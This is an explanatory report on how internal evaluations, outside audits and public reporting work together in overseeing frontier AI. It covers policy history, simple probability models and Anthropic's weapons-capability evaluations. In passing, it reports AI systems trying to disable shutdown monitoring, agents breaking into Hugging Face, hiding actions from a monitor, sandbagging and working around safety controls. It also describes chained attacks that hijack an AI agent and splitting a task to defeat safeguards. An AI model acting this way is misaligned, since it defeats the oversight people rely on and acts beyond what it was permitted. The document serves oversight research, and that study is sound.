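# How internal testing, outside audits and public reporting depend on one another in the oversight of frontier AI

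## What the three checks are and who performs them

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Three kinds of check address the dangers of what they build. In an internal evaluation, the developer tests its own model. In an outside audit, a body outside the company examines the developer's claims, systems or practices, using some information that isn't public. In reporting, the developer (or sometimes an auditor or an employee) tells a government authority or the public what the tests found or what went wrong. Most schemes for overseeing frontier AI combine the three, and much of the debate about them is over how far anyone can rely on one check without the others.

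*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier while its performance is within a year of the best available. A company becomes a frontier developer by training such a model from scratch or by significantly extending one, for instance through further training. A company that only builds a product on another company's model does not qualify. The paper bases its definition on capability, rather than computing power or money spent, because capability is more closely related to the risk. SB 53, California's 2025 law, uses computing power, which is easier to measure. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the developers under the law as those that use an extraordinarily high amount of it.

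### What the developer knows and outsiders do not

Customers see the finished product, while the developer has access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its training data, unreleased versions, versions not trained to refuse requests, and the employees who made the decisions. Developers disclose little of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index of developers' openness, in which average scores were 31% for how they limit risks and 15% for the effects of their models in use. The report draws a parallel with the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's own researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. It suggests that independent assessment could have given policymakers the evidence they needed.

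A developer can know more about its model than anyone else, but it can disclose only what it has found out, and Bommasani and colleagues doubt that developers alone can understand the risks of a technology this new. Brundage and colleagues add that the company that judges whether a model is safe enough also earns money by releasing it, so its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. More expertise would not remove this conflict of interest. Outsiders bring new ideas about what to test and have less to lose from a bad result, but they start out knowing less about the model than the developer's staff.

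### Who does what, and when

| Check | Who performs it | Evidence | When | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | The developer's own staff | Anything the company holds, including unreleased versions | During training, before release, during use | Managers who decide on release; outsiders only if the company shares it |
| Outside audit | Nonprofits, private firms, government institutes | What the developer agrees to show, plus the assessor's own tests | Often shortly before release; sometimes after an incident or over months on site | The developer first, often in full; others often in summary |
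| Report to an authority | The developer; sometimes an assessor or employee | Test results, audit findings, records of incidents | After an incident, or on a schedule | A regulator or other state agency |
| Report to the public | The developer; sometimes the assessor | The same material, with sensitive parts removed | Usually at release; sometimes after an investigation | Customers, researchers, journalists, legislators |

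Staff who evaluate a model usually give it questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, for example in hacking or biology, and others check for unwanted behaviour such as lying. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle in which the company tests the model, fixes problems, tests again, and then decides whether to release it. A safety framework, the developer's written policy on dangerous capabilities, should set out in advance what happens after a bad result.

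An auditor can verify a developer's specific claims, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, or evaluate something by measuring it afresh. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that the developer's own assessments could be one of the main things outsiders verify, to the extent that outsiders can see them. It also describes a range of methods, from "black box" examinations without the company's help to "white box" ones with substantial access to the model. Someone who attacks a public chatbot without any non-public information is doing useful research but not conducting an audit.

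Outside assessors also vary in how independent they are of the developer. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its assessors, never makes payment depend on the results, and reviews and approves what they publish. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish second parties, who work under contract to the developer, from third parties, whose strength is their lack of commercial and contractual ties to it. By that standard, much of what companies call third-party assessment is second-party assessment.

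Reports to authorities can include details that would be dangerous to publish. An agency can use the exact method of an attack to warn the people exposed, but publishing that method would show others how to carry it out. Public reports reach people whom no agency would think to consult. Bommasani and colleagues would often prioritize public disclosure because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology, but they also allow for disclosure only to a government agency or a credible auditor.

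SB 53 divides developers' reports between the public and the state government. Large developers must publish their assessments of catastrophic risk and say what part outside evaluators played, but they send assessments of the risk from their own internal use of models to a state agency, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). In the text of the law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislators say they require incident reports because authorities need to learn of a danger promptly to respond to it.

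### Testing a model, reviewing a safeguard, auditing a company

The phrase "independent assessment" can refer to any of these three jobs, and a good result in one says little about the others.

A model test measures what a model can do or tends to do. Before the release of GPT-5, outside groups tested its ability to work alone for long periods, deceive, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. OpenAI gave the groups testing biology and hacking versions with and without safeguards. Testing both versions shows the model's underlying ability and how much of it users can reach when safeguards are in place. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which might help them spot a model underperforming on purpose.

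A safeguard review tests whether the protections hold. OpenAI describes one in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A team from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The team found two security holes but at first thought other defences made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computers the agent could reach in that session. In 2026 the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring of its own agents, a safeguard that customers never see. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the reviewers found a way for an agent to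 hide hundreds of its actions from the monitor.

An audit of a company checks whether the organisation as a whole does what it claims. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model may do well on every test even though thieves can copy its weights or managers overrule the people who ran the tests. The evidence for a company audit therefore includes governance records, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. Little of this happens yet, and the best current practice is at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much trust an audit's conclusion deserves.

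Outsiders can also examine the developer's tests instead of running their own. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained the model toward dangerous uses to see how dangerous it could become. Few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated that work, so OpenAI had outside assessors criticise the method and results, and it changed the procedure in response. Transluce, a research nonprofit, took on a similar job in November 2026. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception and manipulation. Such a review takes few resources for what it covers, but it can only be as good as the records of the tests under review.

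### Harm before release

Developers use new models inside the company before they sell them, and they may never sell some of them. This is called internal deployment. The internal model may have fewer restrictions than the public version and access to more valuable things, such as the company's own code. An examination of the public product does not cover internal deployment.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that rules should apply to AI before release, just as biosecurity law governs work inside a laboratory whether or not a product ever leaves it. They cite a test of OpenAI's o1 in which the model, led to believe that its developers were monitoring it and would shut it down for pursuing its goal, tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases, though they do not regard this or similar results as proof of immediate danger. The case for such rules grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's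 agents, running in an evaluation, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A check that begins at release would have come too late. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers' published frameworks to cover risk from internal use, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *California's SB 53*, although developers may redact the frameworks to protect trade secrets and security.

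### One finding, followed from test to public

In a hypothetical case, a developer's security team gives an unreleased model, with its refusals switched off, a copy of a hospital group's network and tells it to seize control. The model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts. Under the company's safety framework, that is a dangerous capability, so engineers train the model to refuse such requests and add a monitor. In the next round of tests, the model refuses all 500 requests for an attack.

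An outside auditor receives both versions and the monitor's logs. She writes her own tasks and discovers that the guarded model will carry out the attack if a user splits it into a dozen innocent-looking jobs. She also asks who has been using the unguarded version and learns that the company's programmers have been using it as a coding assistant for a month. The security team had missed the weakness in the guarded model and had never considered the programmers' use of the unguarded one to be part of its job.

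The company gives the authority a report with the dozen steps, the name of the faulty hospital software and the dates of the internal use. Officials can then warn hospitals. They can also warn other developers, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats another's. For the public, the company publishes a system card, the document that a developer releases with a model. The company states there that the model can attack networks of this kind, that an auditor got past the safeguard and that engineers have repaired it, but leaves out the dozen steps. Readers can't confirm the repair from the system card alone, though they can ask whether the auditor tested it again.

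### History: 2019 to 2024

Public documentation came first. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed "model cards", short documents that accompany a trained model and state its intended uses and performance. Today's much longer system cards descend from them. Outside testing before release became a regular practice at OpenAI with GPT-4, in March 2023, when the company gave early versions to independent groups. OpenAI chose which groups to invite and has continued to do so for later models.

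In 2023 the Biden administration and the G7 secured voluntary commitments from companies to publish transparency reports. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), leading developers pledged to support outside evaluation and external red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. There was already disagreement about whether voluntary commitments were enough. NTIA concluded in March 2024 that AI needed both internal and independent evaluation. In public comments to NTIA, Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, while OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments.

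Governments also began to test models themselves. Britain and the United States founded the first AI safety institutes, and a network of ten nations followed, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to new models before and after release. That November the two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The American institute is now CAISI, and the British one is the AI Security Institute. The institutes' access to models depended on the developers' consent. California nearly adopted stricter rules in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill, SB 1047, and commissioned the study by Bommasani and colleagues that led to SB 53.

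### The position in late 2026

Outside assessment now has support from nearly every side, but its terms are unsettled. The six companies in a voluntary White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology found other proposals in state legislatures, Congress and industry, which it surveys in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). One federal bill would require audits of leading developers twice a year but freeze state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, as reported in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Assessors' access is just as contentious. In September, OpenAI's chief executive,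 Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company named the first four assessors to work inside it in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

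## Telling whether two checks complement or replace each other

Most writers on frontier AI oversight hold that the checks fail without one another. Bommasani and colleagues call disclosure by companies necessary but insufficient, because someone independent has to verify it. They cite the tobacco industry as a warning. In the 1950s researchers found strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, and the manufacturers' own research confirmed the harm, yet the manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues also say that incident reports complement controlled trials and large studies of AI in use but can't substitute for them.

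Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone can't show how far a developer deserves trust, because many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and most outsiders would need an expert to interpret them. They say auditing complements a company's internal practices and government regulation but doesn't replace either. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, likewise says outside assessments complement internal safety processes but don't replace them.

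In these texts "complement" mostly has its everyday meaning, that each check adds something, which is true of almost any two checks that aren't identical. Someone dividing a budget between two checks needs to know whether one becomes more or less useful when the other is strong. Poor internal testing is a reason to fix the testing first if audits are more useful at companies that test well, and a reason to send auditors if audits are less useful there. The published arguments rarely separate these two cases. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), which proposes a unit inside the company to examine its own controls, leaves the respective roles of that unit, outside evaluators, safety teams and the board to future research.

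Economists have a definition for the stronger claim. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on organisations, credits it to Paul Milgrom and John Roberts: two activities are complements when doing more of one increases the return from doing more of the other. If P(x, y) is the benefit from two checks of strength x and y, they are complements when, for every x₂ > x₁ and y₂ > y₁,

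P(x₂, y₂) − P(x₂, y₁) > P(x₁, y₂) − P(x₁, y₁).

If the inequality is reversed, the two checks are substitutes. When they are complements, their benefit is called strictly supermodular, because "supermodular" alone usually also allows the two sides to be equal. Yildiz adds, in the lecture slides *Supermodularity*, that activities can also be complementary because one makes the other possible. For example, an auditor can verify a test's log only if someone ran the test.

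All the numbers below are illustrative. They show how the reasoning works and are not estimates of any real system.

### Checks in series

Suppose that someone corrects a hazard only after three steps. A test must generate evidence of the hazard, which happens with probability g. Someone must then verify the evidence (probability v), and the verified evidence must reach a person able to act, who does so (probability r). Each probability assumes that the step before it succeeded, so

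P = g × v × r.

With g = 0.8, v = 0.7 and r = 0.5, P is 0.28. A reform of the reporting channel that raises r to 0.9 increases P to 0.504, a gain of 0.224. If v is only 0.35, the same reform increases P by 0.112. Halving v halves the gain from better reporting, so verification and reporting are complements. If any of the three steps never succeeds, the other two achieve nothing. An overseer who believes that v is 0.7 when it is 0.35 also thinks the system corrects twice as many hazards as it does.

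Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only that it thought about safety before releasing a model. An auditor can confirm this claim with near certainty and learn nothing about any hazard. For this reason, they want auditors to assess companies against outside standards as well as against the companies' own claims. Of the three things they say safety and security require (adequate standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do), an audit mainly supplies the evidence.

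The chain can also fail at its last step. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, as of 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish. Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decide what they publish, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but doesn't seek approval over full texts. If an evaluator verifies a danger but can't tell anyone outside the company, v improves but the company still sets r.

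Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model of production, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, has the same multiplicative form. In the model, one worker's mistake can ruin what all the others have made, so an economy produces most when the best workers work together. In oversight, that would mean sending the best auditors to the developers with the best tests. For example, two developers with one hazard each might have g of 0.9 and 0.4, and two auditors might have v of 0.8 and 0.3. If the authority always acts, pairing the stronger auditor with the stronger developer and the weaker with the weaker corrects 0.84 hazards on average, while the opposite pairing corrects 0.59.

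Kremer's rule of pairing strong with strong fails if the developer with poor tests also has more hazards, because it leaves that developer with the weaker auditor. Careless workers make a factory produce less, but a careless developer may create more danger. If the developer with poor tests has five hazards and the other has one, pairing strong with strong corrects 1.32 hazards on average, while the opposite pairing corrects 1.87.

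The strict product also leaves out something ordinary, which is that managers often fix what their own staff find without waiting for an auditor. Let m be the share of internal findings that the company corrects unprompted, and suppose the outside route works equally well on the rest:

P = g × [m + (1 − m) × v × r].

With m = 0.4 and the other figures as before, P is 0.488. Raising r to 0.9 now increases P by about 0.134, compared with 0.224 when the company fixed nothing by itself. Verification and reporting still complement each other, but together they substitute for the company's own willingness to act. A conscientious developer may be right that outside scrutiny changes little in its own case, but an overseer can't infer from that the effect of scrutiny on a developer with a lower m.

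### Checks in parallel

Two checks may instead look for the same hazard, with either one enough to find it. If the first finds it with probability a and the second, independently, with probability b, then

P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

With a = 0.6, raising b from 0.5 to 0.9 increases P from 0.80 to 0.96, a gain of 0.16. With a = 0.3, the same improvement increases P from 0.65 to 0.93, a gain of 0.28. These checks are substitutes, because improving the second adds more when the first is weak and misses more.

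Much of the case that Bommasani and colleagues make for third-party assessment fits this pattern. They argue that thousands of outsiders are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs, and that outsiders come from more varied places and disciplines and so notice what the developer's staff overlook. These are good reasons to want outside assessment, but also reasons to expect it to matter less as the developer's own tests improve. Two checks that are substitutes in this sense can still both be worth having. At a = 0.6, adding a second check with b = 0.5 raises detection by 0.20.

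A developer might respond to the second check by neglecting the first. If neglect lowered a from 0.6 to 0.3 after auditors with b = 0.5 arrived, detection would rise only from 0.60 to 0.65, and most of the benefit would be lost. Brundage and colleagues expect the opposite response, since a company that anticipates an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. Both responses are plausible, but neglect is more likely where a bad audit result has few consequences for the company.

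The word "assessment" doesn't reveal which arrangement an overseer is getting. The Frontier Model Forum divides third-party work by function, and the functions belong in different places in the formulas:

- Confirmation examines the developer's own tests, for example by running them again or reviewing their design. It is a step in a series, and its value depends on the tests.
- Robustness work uses methods that the assessor chooses, including attacks on the safeguards. It runs in parallel with the developer's tests.
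- Supplementation lends the developer expertise or staff for its own assessment. It raises the quality of the internal check without adding a separate one.

Two kinds of confirmation, reviewing a test's design and repeating the test, can also partly substitute for each other in finding errors in a company's evaluation, even though both are steps in a longer series. A reviewer who studies the design of a biological weapons test may notice that it measures general knowledge of microbiology. The Forum says such a review can't catch mistakes in how the staff ran the test. An assessor who repeats the test with the same questions may catch those mistakes but will probably reproduce the design flaw.

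### One fault that defeats both

The formula for parallel checks assumes that they fail independently. Often they don't. A model that recognises tests may behave well for the company and the auditor alike. Both may rely on the same public set of questions, or the company may test one version of a model, hand the auditor the same version and put a different one into use. Such a fault is a common-cause failure. If it occurs with probability c and defeats both checks whenever it does,

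P = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)].

Suppose one check has a 0.6 chance of catching a problem (a) and another has a 0.5 chance (b), except when a shared blind spot makes both miss it, which has a 0.3 chance (c). The chance that at least one check catches the problem (P) would be 0.80 without the blind spot, but is 0.56 with it. While c stays at 0.3, improving the checks cannot raise P above 0.70. Raising b to 0.9 adds 0.112 to P, while cutting c to 0.1 adds 0.16, so the overseer in this example should pay for a different kind of test before a better one of the same kind.

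The calculation uses 0.6 and 0.5 as detection rates for hazards that the common fault doesn't affect. If the testers measured those rates across all hazards, the rates already include the effect of the common fault, and the combined rate is about 0.67. Both results are below 0.80. Anyone combining two detection rates should ask which hazards each rate covers and whether both checks missed the same ones.

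Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* argues for outside auditors partly because several independent audits reduce the chance of failure, and do so more when their methods are less correlated. Apollo conducts such audits and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it. The paper also gives a social cause of correlated failure, which is that a company's internal auditors may go easy on colleagues they don't want to slow down. Outside auditors don't face that pressure, though those who need the company's next contract may feel something similar.

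Safety engineers usually picture layers of defence with James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that each barrier between a hazard and its victims has holes that open and close at random, and harm gets through when the holes line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes Reason's distinction between active failures (errors by front-line workers) and latent failures (such as poor management decisions or flawed designs). The idea of latent failure applies well to AI developers. If managers allow three days for all testing before a release, internal staff and outside assessors will both miss whatever takes a week to find.

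The assumption that faults are random fits poorly when an opponent is searching for weaknesses. Two independent barriers that each stop 80% of random faults together let through 4%. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 4% chance of success, has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better because they learn from failures and combine weaknesses, as the CAISI team did with two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that had looked useless at first. A capable model pursuing a goal of its own could search in the same way. An overseer therefore can't estimate the risk from such opponents by multiplying the rates at which each barrier fails against accidents.

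### When the company decides whether to disclose

So far r has been a fixed number, but much of it depends on a choice by the company. Consider a company that weighs only costs. Disclosing a danger costs it D, in lost sales, delay or lawsuits. If it conceals the danger, someone discovers the concealment with probability p, and the company then pays a penalty F. It discloses if

D < p × F.

With D = 10 and F = 50, p must exceed 0.2. The table compares three invented regimes, all with D = 10.

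| Regime | Chance of discovery (p) | Penalty (F) | Expected penalty (pF) | Does the company disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough audits, token fine | 0.9 | 8 | 7.2 | No |
| Heavy fine, hardly any audits | 0.05 | 150 | 7.5 | No |
| Some of each | 0.4 | 50 | 20 | Yes |

The expected penalty is the probability of discovery, p, multiplied by the penalty, F, so raising either one has more effect when the other is higher. If the penalty is smaller than the cost of disclosure, even certain discovery doesn't change the company's decision, and if nobody discovers anything, no penalty is large enough. The decision changes only when the expected penalty exceeds the cost of disclosure. At F = 50, raising p from 0.05 to 0.15 has no effect on this company, so a small audit programme could look useless until it raises p past the threshold.

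Critics who say reviews need consequences are describing the first row. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected to a federal plan for early access to new models on the grounds that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and Apollo Research says that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them. Tobacco illustrates the second row. The companies' 1998 settlement with American states required payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years, according to Bommasani and colleagues, but it came 44 years after the public statements of 1954. At an interest rate of 5%, a penalty of 50 due in 44 years is worth about 6 today, less than the 10 that disclosure would cost.

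Several people can discover a concealment, so p combines the chances of discovery from parallel checks. Suppose that auditors would discover it with probability 0.10 and that an employee would report it with probability 0.15. Neither figure reaches the 0.2 needed for the company to disclose, but together they give 0.235. The two checks are substitutes as sources of discovery, but in this example the company discloses only if both exist. This helps make sense of Brundage and colleagues' view that legal protection for whistleblowers complements audits. They expect fewer misleading statements when staff feel safe to report them.

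*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) develops a more detailed game of this type for machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. The company's payoff is the usefulness of its model minus the expected loss from being caught, which includes a fine and the drop in performance when it has to carry out the unlearning after all. The company and the auditor each choose without seeing the other's move, as with unannounced inspections. If a company caught concealing a danger must also pay the fine and then disclose anyway, the condition for disclosure becomes D < p(F + D), and the discovery rate needed in the example falls from 0.2 to about 0.17. The required rate is higher if the company profits from the delay.

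In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed a well-known theory that companies would disclose even without a penalty for staying silent. For example, suppose four developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, known only to themselves. Customers assume that a silent developer has the average score of 60, so the developers with 90 and 70 publish. The average of the silent ones drops to 40, so the developer with 50 publishes too. Customers can then infer that the one still silent has the lowest score.

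The argument holds only if customers know that each developer has a score, customers can check what developers say, and disclosure costs nothing. Frontier AI meets none of these conditions well. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer kept a bad result quiet or never ran the test. If they believe that half of the silent developers ran no test and would score 60 on average, they will estimate a score of 45 for the developer with 30. The theory is hard to reconcile with the low scores for openness in the 2024 index and with the experience of insiders. In an open letter of June 2024, described in Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024), current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind said that companies had only weak obligations to share risk information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and that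 not all of them would do so voluntarily. SB 53 has since created some obligations in California.

An auditor can supply two of the missing conditions by confirming that a test took place and that the published result is the real one. Bommasani and colleagues predict a "race to the top" once companies both disclose their safety measures and submit them to verification, because anyone could then see which companies fall behind. Their prediction resembles Grossman and Milgrom's argument but adds the verification that Grossman and Milgrom take for granted.

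A duty to disclose can also make things worse, because a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less. In the series example, if a strict new duty raises r from 0.5 to 0.9 but leads the company to test so little that g falls from 0.8 to 0.4, P drops from 0.28 to 0.252. The definition of complements doesn't capture this effect, because it compares one check at two strengths while the other stays fixed, and here the company changes one in response to the other. To counter this, an overseer can require a minimum amount of testing or protect those who report. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of reactions to vaccines, and suggest that reporting works better when the people who report share an interest in fixing the problem or have legal protection.

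### The same pair can be both

Researchers can measure whether one thing can replace another, and the answer depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, gave simulated auditors different amounts of access to a model's internal workings, data (the number of queries they could make) and computing power. Each auditor was a small neural network, trained in stages from the least access to the most, with what it had learned at each stage frozen before the next was added. The researchers recorded the best score for each combination and drew lines connecting combinations with equal scores. If a line runs from high access and little data to low access and a lot of data, an auditor could use more of one to make up for less of the other.

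The trade-off between access, data and computing power depended on the task. For estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, data and computing power mattered more than access. For detecting a developer who passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another, access was decisive. For catching lies by four large language models, the first layer of internal access was crucial, and extra data and computing power helped modestly. On kinds of lie the auditor hadn't been trained on, more access didn't always help, though more computing power still did. The first two tasks used small models built for the experiment, and all three compared resources within one audit, so these trade-offs don't carry over to whole checks. The same method can still be used to compare two checks, by choosing an outcome, strengthening one check, and seeing whether the other becomes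 more or less valuable for that outcome.

Whether internal evaluation and outside audit complement or replace each other depends on the outcome being measured. Suppose first that the outcome is detection, and that an auditor running her own tests finds each hazard with probability 0.5. If the company's tests find 30% of hazards, hers add another 35% of all hazards; if the company's tests find 60%, hers add 20%, so better internal testing makes her less useful. Now suppose that the outcome is correction, and that managers ignore their own staff's warnings until an outsider has confirmed them and an authority has acted. With v = 0.7 and r = 0.5, her confirmation leads to the correction of 10.5% of all hazards when the company finds 30% of them and 21% when it finds 60%, so the same improvement in internal testing makes her twice as useful.

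In the earlier hospital case, the checks both replace and complement each other. When the auditor discovered that a user could split an attack into innocent-looking jobs, she made up for a gap in the security team's tests, and a better team would have left her less to find. When she tests the repair, she depends on engineers who understood the fault and recorded their changes. Incident reports and large studies of AI in use can also be related in both ways. A report makes a study more valuable if it describes a harm nobody had thought to study, but less valuable if the study would have found that harm anyway.

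If a company's tests are poor, an outside auditor helps most by running her own. If the tests are good but managers ignore the results, more tests will help little, and the auditor should instead confirm the staff's findings and report them to someone who can stop the release.

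## Running internal evaluations and monitoring

A developer that evaluates its own model describes the threat, sets a capability threshold, draws out the model's full ability, tests the safeguards, decides, and then monitors use. A current example is Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model treats it as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. Much of the reasoning relies on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company had described three weeks earlier in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is for vetted customers.

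### From threat to threshold

A useful threat description specifies who might cause the harm, what they would have to do and what stops them now. Anthropic looks at whether a model can help someone through the long series of difficult tasks that a weapon requires, rather than whether it will answer a single dangerous question. The company describes two threats. CB-1 (for "chemical and biological") concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new one but lacks the world-leading specialist it would need.

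A model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic training obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the CB-2 threshold if it can functionally substitute for a missing specialist.

Anthropic sets numerical marks for individual tests, but neither threshold is itself a number. On two long virology tasks, it considers a score above 0.80 notable. On a set of multiple-choice questions about virology, the mark is 0.221, the average score of human experts. Even if a model passes every mark, people can still disagree about whether its help is "significant". Anthropic chose the threats, the wording of the thresholds, the tests and the marks.

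### Drawing out what the model can do

If a model refuses to answer, its score doesn't measure its knowledge. Anthropic therefore ran the expert exercises and the CB-1 tests mainly on an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the usual safeguards. Participants generally had web search and research tools. Even this version sometimes refused or underperformed, but Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

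A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had a model check them for sandbagging or refusals. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on his blog thezvi, that this check depends on the tested model revealing its intention in its visible reasoning at least some of the time.

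Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the long virology tasks and 0.58 on the multiple-choice questions, passing the threshold for each. The human judgements varied more. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's), and none gave it a 4. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The median rating from biology experts was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time.

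The evidence closest to the CB-2 question came from a defensive exercise. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one plant disease team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

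This result suggests that the model can supply much of a missing specialist's knowledge, at least in planning. But Anthropic also reports that the model lacks original ideas, has poor strategic judgement, and makes mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. The company concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. The exercise doesn't settle the question, because the generalists all had doctorates and only produced a plan on paper.

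### Safeguards and the decision

For models it treats as having CB-1 capabilities, Anthropic uses classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations as they happen), controls who gets an exemption, rewards people who report weaknesses, and protects the weights from theft. In some areas, the safety of Opus 5.5 depends more on these outer safeguards. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison.

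Developers test safeguards by attacking them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used human experts, outside testers and more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. It continued testing after release. Even a search on this scale can't prove that no weaknesses remain. Developers also have to decide how many legitimate requests they are willing to block. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily accepted more false alarms about hacking in return for a wider safety margin.

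Anthropic then found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and no improvement on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. It released Opus 5.5 as a CB-1 model, with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1.

Anthropic handled doubt differently at the two thresholds. It says it's hard to be fully confident that Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-1, but treats the model as if it does, as a precaution. That requires little extra from the company, because the safeguards for CB-1 already exist. At CB-2, it judged, despite some doubt, that the model had not crossed the threshold, although it added restrictions on biology research that could be used for good or harm.

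The people who make these decisions work for the company or sit on its governing bodies. According to Mowshowitz on thezvi, one team assessed Opus 4.6's capabilities, a second criticised the assessment, the Responsible Scaling Officer received it and the chief executive had the final say. In his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he notes that Anthropic's 2026 policy gives the board and others a veto at major advances in capability, but that the company can change the policy at any time.

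### Monitoring, and what only insiders can see

Monitoring should begin before the release decision, because staff use the model before then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the company's monitoring of internal use into reviews after the model has acted and interventions that can block an action. The report covers monitoring during training and evaluations as well as everyday work.

Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 had worked around a safety control to finish a user's task. Anthropic says these made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions and that the model was not pursuing a goal of its own in any of them. To interpret that figure, a reader also needs to know how many completions were monitored, since 0.01% of 100 million would be 10,000 cases, and what share of all internal use the monitoring covered.

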